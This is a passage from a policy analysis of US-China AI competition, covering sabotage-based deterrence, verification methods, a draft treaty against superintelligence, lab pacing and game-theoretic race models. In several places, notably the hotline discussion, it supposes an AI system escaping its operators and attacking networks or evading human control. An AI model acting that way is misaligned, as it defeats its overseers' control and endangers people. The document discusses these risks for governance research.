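All these figures exclude unreleased models, which would matter most to a government planning its security. They also cannot show how large the lead would be without chip controls. After four years of controls, China is months behind rather than years. Critics can call that a failure, while supporters can answer that China might have caught up without them. Moonshot's forecast and the warning that the new rule could delay Z.AI favour the supporters' view, though neither proves that a lead of a year or more is achievable.

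### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that cannot count on a long lead might instead threaten to stop its rival from getting one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project. Rivals have reason to do so because they would be at that state's mercy if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the system.

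Sabotage could begin with spying and go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could openly attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position. But the threat deters only if a state can see what its rival is doing and knows what would justify an attack. The state also needs weapons that work and some way to stop the conflict from escalating.

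A rival's progress in AI is hard to see because much of it is in software. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot detect a new training method that gets far more out of the same chips. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warned that a state relying on outward signs such as data centres could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence services have other sources, since AI companies employ many people and protect their secrets badly. Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) supports their point about poor security, recounting how the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

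This reply creates a problem for anyone who wants both a lead and deterrence. To keep its lead, a laboratory must shut out foreign spies, but the rival can then no longer see whether the laboratory is close to a breakthrough, and may have to guess.

The trigger is no easier to settle. MAIM's proponents worry most about the point at which AI systems run AI research with little human help and each generation quickly builds a better one. A company is likely to reach that point gradually, handing over one kind of task after another. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a line drawn there would leave too little time to act, so states would need to draw it earlier. An earlier line would reduce the risk of surprise, but it would also forbid work that companies consider ordinary business. MAIM's defenders can fairly say that states have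 lived with vague red lines before, but a confident government is likely to test such a line, even if it may restrain a cautious one.

Even a successful attack may only delay the project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them. A developer can likewise restart a training run from a saved copy. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state could protect its AI projects. It could harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival enough transparency or shared technology to make an attack unattractive. If both states hardened their sites, deterrence by sabotage would weaken. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather keep the sites vulnerable, and suggest building data centres far from cities so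 that a strike would kill fewer people.

Control of escalation is the weakest part of the scheme. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers may soon be able to do. Covert sabotage avoids an open confrontation, but Mueller points out that the victim may not know whom to punish. A state may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. An open strike on the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

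James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the stakes justify that risk. He argues that advanced AI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike, or build a perfect defense against them. A state far behind in AI could still deter an invasion. On his view, a state that lost the race would be worse off but would survive, although leaders might act on the belief that it would not.

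### Would anyone spend the lead?

A lead improves safety only if the leader gives up part of it to work on safety. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that racing ahead of China would leave "only" a couple of months to solve every safety problem. The public figures for the lead in late 2026 are close to that, and well short of Aschenbrenner's one or two years. AI that speeds up research might allow more safety work each month, but it would also speed up the rival's efforts to catch up.

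The three-month lead also does not belong to any one company. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it long before Moonshot did. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay only while it is clearly ahead. The US government could solve the domestic part of the problem by ordering every American laboratory to wait, but Trump's September remarks suggest little interest in doing so.

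Theft could also end the lead suddenly. Harjas fears that China would steal a system capable of doing AI research just when the United States needed time to make it safe. Aschenbrenner shared the worry, and his argument for a lead depends on the much stricter security he wanted at the laboratories.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a more basic doubt about what a lead would achieve. He is replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how an advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. He also asks how China would react to the prospect of an overwhelming American advantage. One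 possible reaction, described in MAIM, is sabotage.

### Controls as something to trade

Chip controls may give China less reason to cooperate. They support the view in Beijing that American safety proposals are another form of containment, and they push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Bessent told CNBC there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will lose its hold over China's chip supply and a useful source of information about it.

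Supporters reply that controls give a government bargaining power, because it can offer or withhold a year's progress instead of asking for restraint as a favour. Under the example agreement, the United States could license more chips for Chinese data centres that admit monitors, and cut off supplies if China expelled the monitors. Moonshot's reported forecast gives a rough idea of what such access is worth. The controls have not yet ended diplomacy. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. However, China gave up little in that agreement compared with what it would give up under a ceiling on training runs.

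The bargain works only if Washington is willing to lift controls in exchange for safety commitments. So far it has eased controls in exchange for other things. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent share of the revenue for the US government. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his forecasts have fared, counts looser export controls among the developments that ran against his expectations. China might reasonably conclude that it can get chips without accepting inspectors, or that Washington would keep the controls even if it accepted them. The offer to lift controls also loses value as Chinese chips improve, so a government that wants to use it has a reason to negotiate soon.

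RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government, recommends keeping several of these options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy in which the United States seeks geopolitical advantage while investing in tools to track computing at home and abroad and to verify possible agreements. Someone who expects every treaty to fail would still want most of those tools. A president deciding whether there is time to pause needs to know how far behind China is, including in models it has not released. If the president is considering sabotaging a Chinese data centre, he or she needs to know what its chips are computing, with more certainty than an inspector who can ask for another visit.

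## The case that rivals can compete and still bind each other

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated agreements with the Soviet Union as part of military planning. They wrote that America's military relation with its potential enemies was "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Each superpower wanted to come out ahead in a war, but both would lose from one that started by accident, and both were paying for weapons that largely cancelled each other out. Schelling and Halperin therefore gave arms control three purposes: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it.

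Rivals can do this without being friends or even reducing their weapons. In his article *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year, Schelling called arms control an extension of traditional strategy and doubted that it would always reduce armaments. For instance, a government might sensibly spend more on hardened missile silos if missiles that could survive an attack made both sides less tempted to strike first.

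By the same reasoning, Washington and Beijing could keep competing for the best chips and models while agreeing to prevent a few outcomes that neither wants. People who hold this view disagree about how much to ask for, with proposals ranging from little more than a hotline to a worldwide halt to the most advanced research. A state needs to know more about what its rival is doing when an agreement requires it to give up more.

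### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents unauthorised detonation, typically by requiring a code that the troops holding the weapon do not have. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying these locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, including weapons for allied forces.

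The United States also told the Soviet Union about the locks, out of self-interest, because an unauthorized Soviet missile launch would kill as many Americans as an authorized one. Accounts differ on how much the Americans disclosed. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the Americans shared "basic designs". Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose study they cite, says only that the Americans shared the concept. Even the concept would have been useful, because a government that knows such a lock is possible can have its own engineers work on one. Bucknall and colleagues think the exchange was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

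The Americans did not have to inspect any Soviet warheads. They would be safer if the Soviet Union fitted locks and would lose very little if it did nothing.

Few AI safety techniques are as convenient to share as a warhead lock, which does not make the weapon more powerful. A method that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This helps stop the model from giving harmful answers, but it also makes it a better product. A country that taught its rival such a method would be helping a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a better candidate would be a technique that reliably reduces the risk of a system copying and improving itself without human approval. A state could share it if the details gave away nothing sensitive.

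### What rivals could teach each other about AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of joint work: verification research, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and methods for evaluating models. For each, they asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on the other two.

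Verification research suits cooperation between rivals because its purpose is to confirm what a developer already says about a system. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used does nothing to improve the next run. But designing such a method may require close knowledge of the other side's hardware, and a dishonest partner could build in a hidden flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

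Protocols are written procedures based on what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. One useful protocol would be a common definition of an "AI incident", since governments that want to exchange warnings have to agree on what warrants one. The danger here is political, because governments and companies often use standard-setting to favour themselves, and negotiators may water down the science to reach a text everyone can sign.

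Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Researchers could run safety experiments on a jointly owned computing cluster, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous model. Software for running tests is less risky, and the British government has already published its own.

Evaluations are the most awkward of the four. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get the best possible performance from it, and the same techniques can make the model better in general. Telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in tests, but it also improved results on so many tasks that some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives a military developer a score to aim for.

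Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, among the most valuable things the two countries could share. The two views are compatible if governments exchange the outline of their tests and keep the contents secret, which would resemble sharing the concept of the nuclear lock without the design. An American official could explain which abilities the government tests for, how often, and what result would stop a release, without handing over the prompts or any data on pathogens.

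Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most of the Americans' papers have no foreign co-author.

### Warnings and declared training runs

A warning arrangement asks for more than shared techniques, because each side must tell the other about its own failures. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering both military and civilian AI. It borrows the format of an existing forum in which the two armed forces discuss encounters at sea, and it would adapt the defence telephone line for incidents involving military AI. After an incident, the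 two sides would consult and review what had happened. (The section on what the two governments have agreed covers their own incident channel.)

A hotline between rival states is most useful when the state with the problem wants the other to know about it. If an American system escaped its operators and started attacking Chinese networks, Washington would have good reason to call before Beijing assumed the attack was deliberate. A hotline would not reveal a secret training run, because the government conducting it would have no such reason to call.

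A state needs some way to observe what a rival does not disclose. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The host could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own, and the sensors had a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much a flight could reveal. Both the United States and Russia have since left the treaty, but an AI agreement can also set limits in advance on what inspectors may see. In the example agreement, the secretariat receives only a narrow selection of records about each declared run.

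Negotiators would have to decide what those records should prove. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo and the start-up Lucid Computing, offers three examples: that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model in use is the one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Both firms build verification tools and would gain from demand for them, but they point out that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so engineers need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most.

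Shih and colleagues address this stage in a paper published on 24 November 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They draw on lessons from past cooperation to consider the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking claims about AI.

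Broadly, oversight relies on people, such as auditors and inspectors with enough access to notice when something is wrong. Proof relies on mathematics. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Infrastructure relies on equipment in the data centre. Harack and colleagues suggest installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could run computations on material that neither wants to show the other.

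Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary, and each does have limits on its own. A proof that one computation took place does not rule out a second one on other chips. An inspector can count those chips but cannot see what they are computing. Equipment could record the computation, but only where someone has installed it.

The paper is a small example of the cooperation it recommends, since Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together on one of the subjects Bucknall and colleagues considered least risky. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so the newer one is not independent support for that judgement. Ding, who studied the nuclear locks, is also among the authors. Some of the methods are much further along than others, and the paper calls for more research, testing and contact with governments and companies before anyone settles on an arrangement.

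### A treaty against superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. In November 2025 four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to halt that work, possibly for decades. It bans the largest training runs, whereas the example agreement permits a run of any size if its owner declares it.

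| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Above 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Developers had already passed this limit when the draft treaty appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and its technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars or medical technology, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model on the scale of R1.

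To enforce the ceiling, the member states would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Anyone could keep a cluster with the power of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft puts the combined speed of such a cluster at 15,840 trillion operations a second. At full speed, it would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²², the level at which the owner must ask for approval. The chip rule therefore makes it hard to carry out a forbidden run on a single small cluster, but does little to stop medium-sized runs that nobody reports.

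The draft also restricts research, which makes it much more intrusive than a limit on computing alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, without anyone's approval. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. But the small numbers could also make it easier for a state to hide a team.

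The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The council would appoint a director-general to lead the technical body, which could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions. The council would approve challenge inspections too. Its "proactive" decisions need consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as one, either country could apparently block inspections of its own sites. Perhaps partly for this reason, both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence under the draft.

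Taiwan makes most AI chips but could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they propose a similar arrangement for chips.

Enforcement begins with export controls on countries outside the treaty and moves on to diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these fail, members may "disrupt" the offending project. The treaty then relies on the same threat of sabotage as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, although members would be acting on an agreed rule and on evidence inspectors had helped collect. This threat would be easier to use against a small country than against the United States or China, each of which has nuclear weapons and would have a veto.

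Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and a government could abuse its power to monitor researchers. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules as support grows, so they too would begin with steps that need little verification.

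### What one company's restraint achieves

Many people who build the technology want governments to prepare for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

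The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces most of the letter, which says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that his company had helped with the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A sceptic might say that a slowdown binding everyone would suit the companies already ahead. IFP, an American think tank, has turned the request into a recommendation that Washington use government talks with China to write joint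 guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

Anthropic has since delayed training on its own. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a system do what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits.

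The number is small, as expected when competitors keep training and Anthropic keeps doing research. It comes from a model and covers only timing. Six weeks of security work could be useful even if dangerous systems arrive on almost the same date. But restraint by a single company gives everyone very little extra time.

In a rough 2025 estimate, Scher and colleagues found that if the whole United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These figures are for a full stop rather than a six-week delay, so they can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's estimate, but they show why advocates of pacing want both countries involved.

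Fudan University in Shanghai has brought the same reasoning to a Chinese audience by publishing a summary of a proposal to pause. The pause would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for much the same in a September interview with Fortune (2026) about earlier, temporary changes of pace. He called those changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

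### Could modest measures do harm?

Critics of the easier measures worry that they create false comfort. A hotline does not slow AI development, and a government that has just opened one may find it easier to tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. Spending time on easy measures may also make the harder ones more difficult to verify. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread to more places, and governments may start building secret facilities once they understand the stakes, so inspectors might not be able to verify a treaty in five years that they could verify today.

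The objection is strongest against promises that nobody can check. The Center for American Progress argues that AI safety needs time more than chips or money, and urged the United States and China to start creating that time at their September 2026 meeting. One of its proposals was a joint statement by the two presidents. A statement might encourage officials to negotiate, but it would not add any time unless someone then changed what the laboratories were doing.

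That objection is weaker against work on verification itself. Harack and colleagues argue that research now would make later agreements cheaper and ease worries about security. Governments cannot develop and test an instrument in the middle of a crisis, and inspectors who have never worked together will be slow to trust each other's results. A modest measure is therefore worth more if it produces something a stricter agreement would need, such as an accurate count of chips. By that standard, a joint trial of monitoring equipment is more useful than another declaration, even if neither restrains anyone yet.

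### When there is no shared interest

Verification cannot give a government a reason to want restraint. Better inspections would not persuade a president who expects a decisive lead, and MIRI's proposal depends on changing that president's mind first. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to do so. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, or who thinks a hostile power with superintelligence would be nearly as bad as extinction, could see the draft only as giving up an American advantage.

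Verification can, however, help a government discover a shared interest that already exists. A state in a trust dilemma behaves much like one that wants to win, since both keep building. If one side offers a workable way to check compliance and the other accepts, each gains evidence of that interest that public statements could not provide. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a government may turn down inspectors to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

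This objection applies less to measures against accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and meant to stay ahead, but it still benefited if Soviet weapons had better locks. Limits on training runs, by contrast, affect who wins, so each government would accept them only if it preferred a world where both sides are limited to one where it keeps its chance of winning.

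## Do the rivals gain more from joint restraint than from racing?

The United States and China could be racing because each wants to win, or only because each expects the other to race, which is a trust dilemma. A government in a trust dilemma would stop if it had good evidence that its rival had stopped, while one that wants to win would see the same evidence as a chance to get ahead.

### Two games that look alike

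Game theorists distinguish the two cases by giving each outcome a *payoff*, a number showing how much a state values it. Suppose both governments have promised restraint, and each must decide in private whether to keep its promise. The table gives the payoffs to the United States. China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
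| **United States races** | 2 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma. If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 from restraint and 2 from racing. If China races, the United States gets nothing from restraint and 1 from racing. Its choice therefore depends on *p*, how likely it thinks China is to show restraint. The expected value of restraint is 3*p*, and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is above 1/2.

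Early warning lowers that threshold by reducing what the United States loses if China cheats. Suppose it raises the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 0.8, which is still slightly less than the United States would have got by racing from the start. Restraint is now worth 0.8 + 2.2*p* and is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/6, so a president who thought China would probably cheat could still sensibly keep the promise.

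The payoff for racing alone could be 4 rather than the 2 in the first table, because the winner of a one-sided race might gain lasting dominance.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The United States does better by racing whether China restrains itself (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), so restraint isn't worthwhile even if the United States is certain that China will restrain itself. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when joint restraint would have given them 3 each.

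Inspectors can still make restraint the better choice if they catch cheating in time. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the other side then resumes the race, leaving both with 1. The expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 4 − 3*q*. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if *q* is above 1/3, so a state that is sure the other will comply then does better to comply too.

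That result depends on how much the cheat has gained by the time inspectors find out. If the secret run puts the cheat far enough ahead that the resumed race is worth 2 to it, *q* must exceed 1/2. If the resumed race is worth 3 or more, no detection rate is high enough. The required rate also rises with the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 10, inspectors would have to catch more than seven cheats in nine.

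No government could be sure that its rival would comply. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a state in this prisoner's dilemma should comply when it thinks the probability of its rival complying is above 2/3. If the inspections also give early warning, and this raises the payoff for complying while the rival cheats to 0.8, the threshold falls to 2/7.

The order of the payoffs determines which game the two states are playing, but the bars depend on the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody knows. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing in a similar table and warns that only the order of the payoffs deserves much weight. It also disputes that order, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

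### Which game would rational states be playing?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They begin with the premises of people who want to race: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those premises, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to become defenceless has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people who command the system could overthrow their own government.

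They give a state a payoff of 10 if both states show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. (Their table lists the two states' payoffs in the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a state should show restraint if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to comply, which is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

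They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so racing is the safer choice. But if inspections persuaded the United States that the chance of a secret Chinese project was only 5 per cent, restraint would be safer.

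The most questionable part of the argument is the payoff for racing alone. A rival can attack a project only if it knows about it, and Katzke and Futerman assume that such a project would be very hard to hide. They also suggest that two rational states might need little verification, because each would see that the other had nothing to gain by cheating. That holds only if each knows how the other ranks the outcomes, since a rational leader who thinks the chance of losing control is negligible could still cheat.

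Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the ranking vary. In their model, each of two states either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, with a 15 per cent risk. They change the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the cost of losing control of it compared with the benefit of a safe win.

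When that cost is low, both states race, especially if they are nearly level. At a higher cost, they face a trust dilemma, and at a still higher cost, each pauses whatever the other does. The leader can also pause alone, because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller advantage from winning and more uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology both make a pause easier to sustain.

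Roussel and his co-authors think the room for a pause is limited now but growing. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers about how AI will turn out, which cannot show how much of the danger comes from racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This could happen if a state is convinced that its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, because the resulting disaster will then hit it whether or not it holds back. The size of the disaster no longer affects its choice, which depends only on the prize. The same thing happens in a trust dilemma when *p* is close to zero, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They differ over whether anything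 could persuade a state that its rival might stop.

Most of these models treat the decision as a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both companies depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. Both companies do better if they both pace themselves than if they both race when the annual risk of disaster exceeds the extra annual growth in profits from racing. For example, if both companies' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year with racing and 5 per cent with pacing, pacing is better for both when the disaster risk is above about 5 per cent a year.

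Each company would still be tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the trust dilemma. Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because the companies have less to give up. The companies in their model care only about profits, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

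### How reckless would the racers be?

If neither side stops, the danger depends on how much each one cuts back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

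A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding more teams usually does too. The race is safer when teams differ widely in capability, because a team can gain little by skimping on safety.

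In this model, a race is most dangerous when the rivals are evenly matched and know each other's positions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes conditions under which a race with a clear leader is more dangerous. Its model differs mainly in that the two states can wait. In each period, a state can hold back, deploy an older version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy its newest version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Waiting helps because knowledge grows over time.

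Evenly matched rivals may be willing to wait, since neither is losing. A laggard that is far behind has little to gain from deploying a risky system. But a laggard that is fairly capable and dreads the leader's victory will deploy one because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may then take more risks to deploy first. If this is right, export controls that keep China a few months behind could put it in the most dangerous position.

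Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety can make a race riskier. If research makes the newest version somewhat less dangerous, a state that would have held it back may decide to use it, and the total risk can rise. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. This is a reason to be cautious about sharing the safety techniques described in the previous section, but hardly a reason to withhold something like a warhead lock.

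In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people behaved rather like Stafford's laggards. Players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in three versions of a game, each with a different maximum risk. Their unsafe choices followed their position in the race rather than the level of risk or their attitude to it. But the risk fell on the player who took it, and people might be more or less careful if a disaster would also ruin their opponent.

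A leader could try to offer a laggard a deal before the laggard takes dangerous risks. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, the pact holds only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

### When it is dangerous to know where the rival stands

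Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that better information often raises the chance of disaster, although they had expected it to lower the chance. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in three races when teams know nobody's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows every team's.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
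|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability from 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capability from 0 to 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, full information doubles the danger. A team that knows just its own capability takes risks only when it is weak, so a disaster can happen only if the winner, and therefore its rival too, is weak. When both capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. The third row shows that less hostile rivals can benefit from full information. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that can see it is half a point ahead takes no risks, whereas one that cannot see its rival still takes some in case the rival is close.

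In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They add a measure of *decisiveness*, *m*, which sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. If one state's score is *k*₁ and the other's is *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)).

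Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A state half a point ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent if *m* is 6, so cutting corners is much more tempting in a decisive race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two hostile states, with enmity at 0.9 and capability ranging from 0 to 1.44. They find that when *m* is above about 6, a race is more dangerous if the states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When *m* is lower, public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and states that learn they are close have less to gain from a small advantage.

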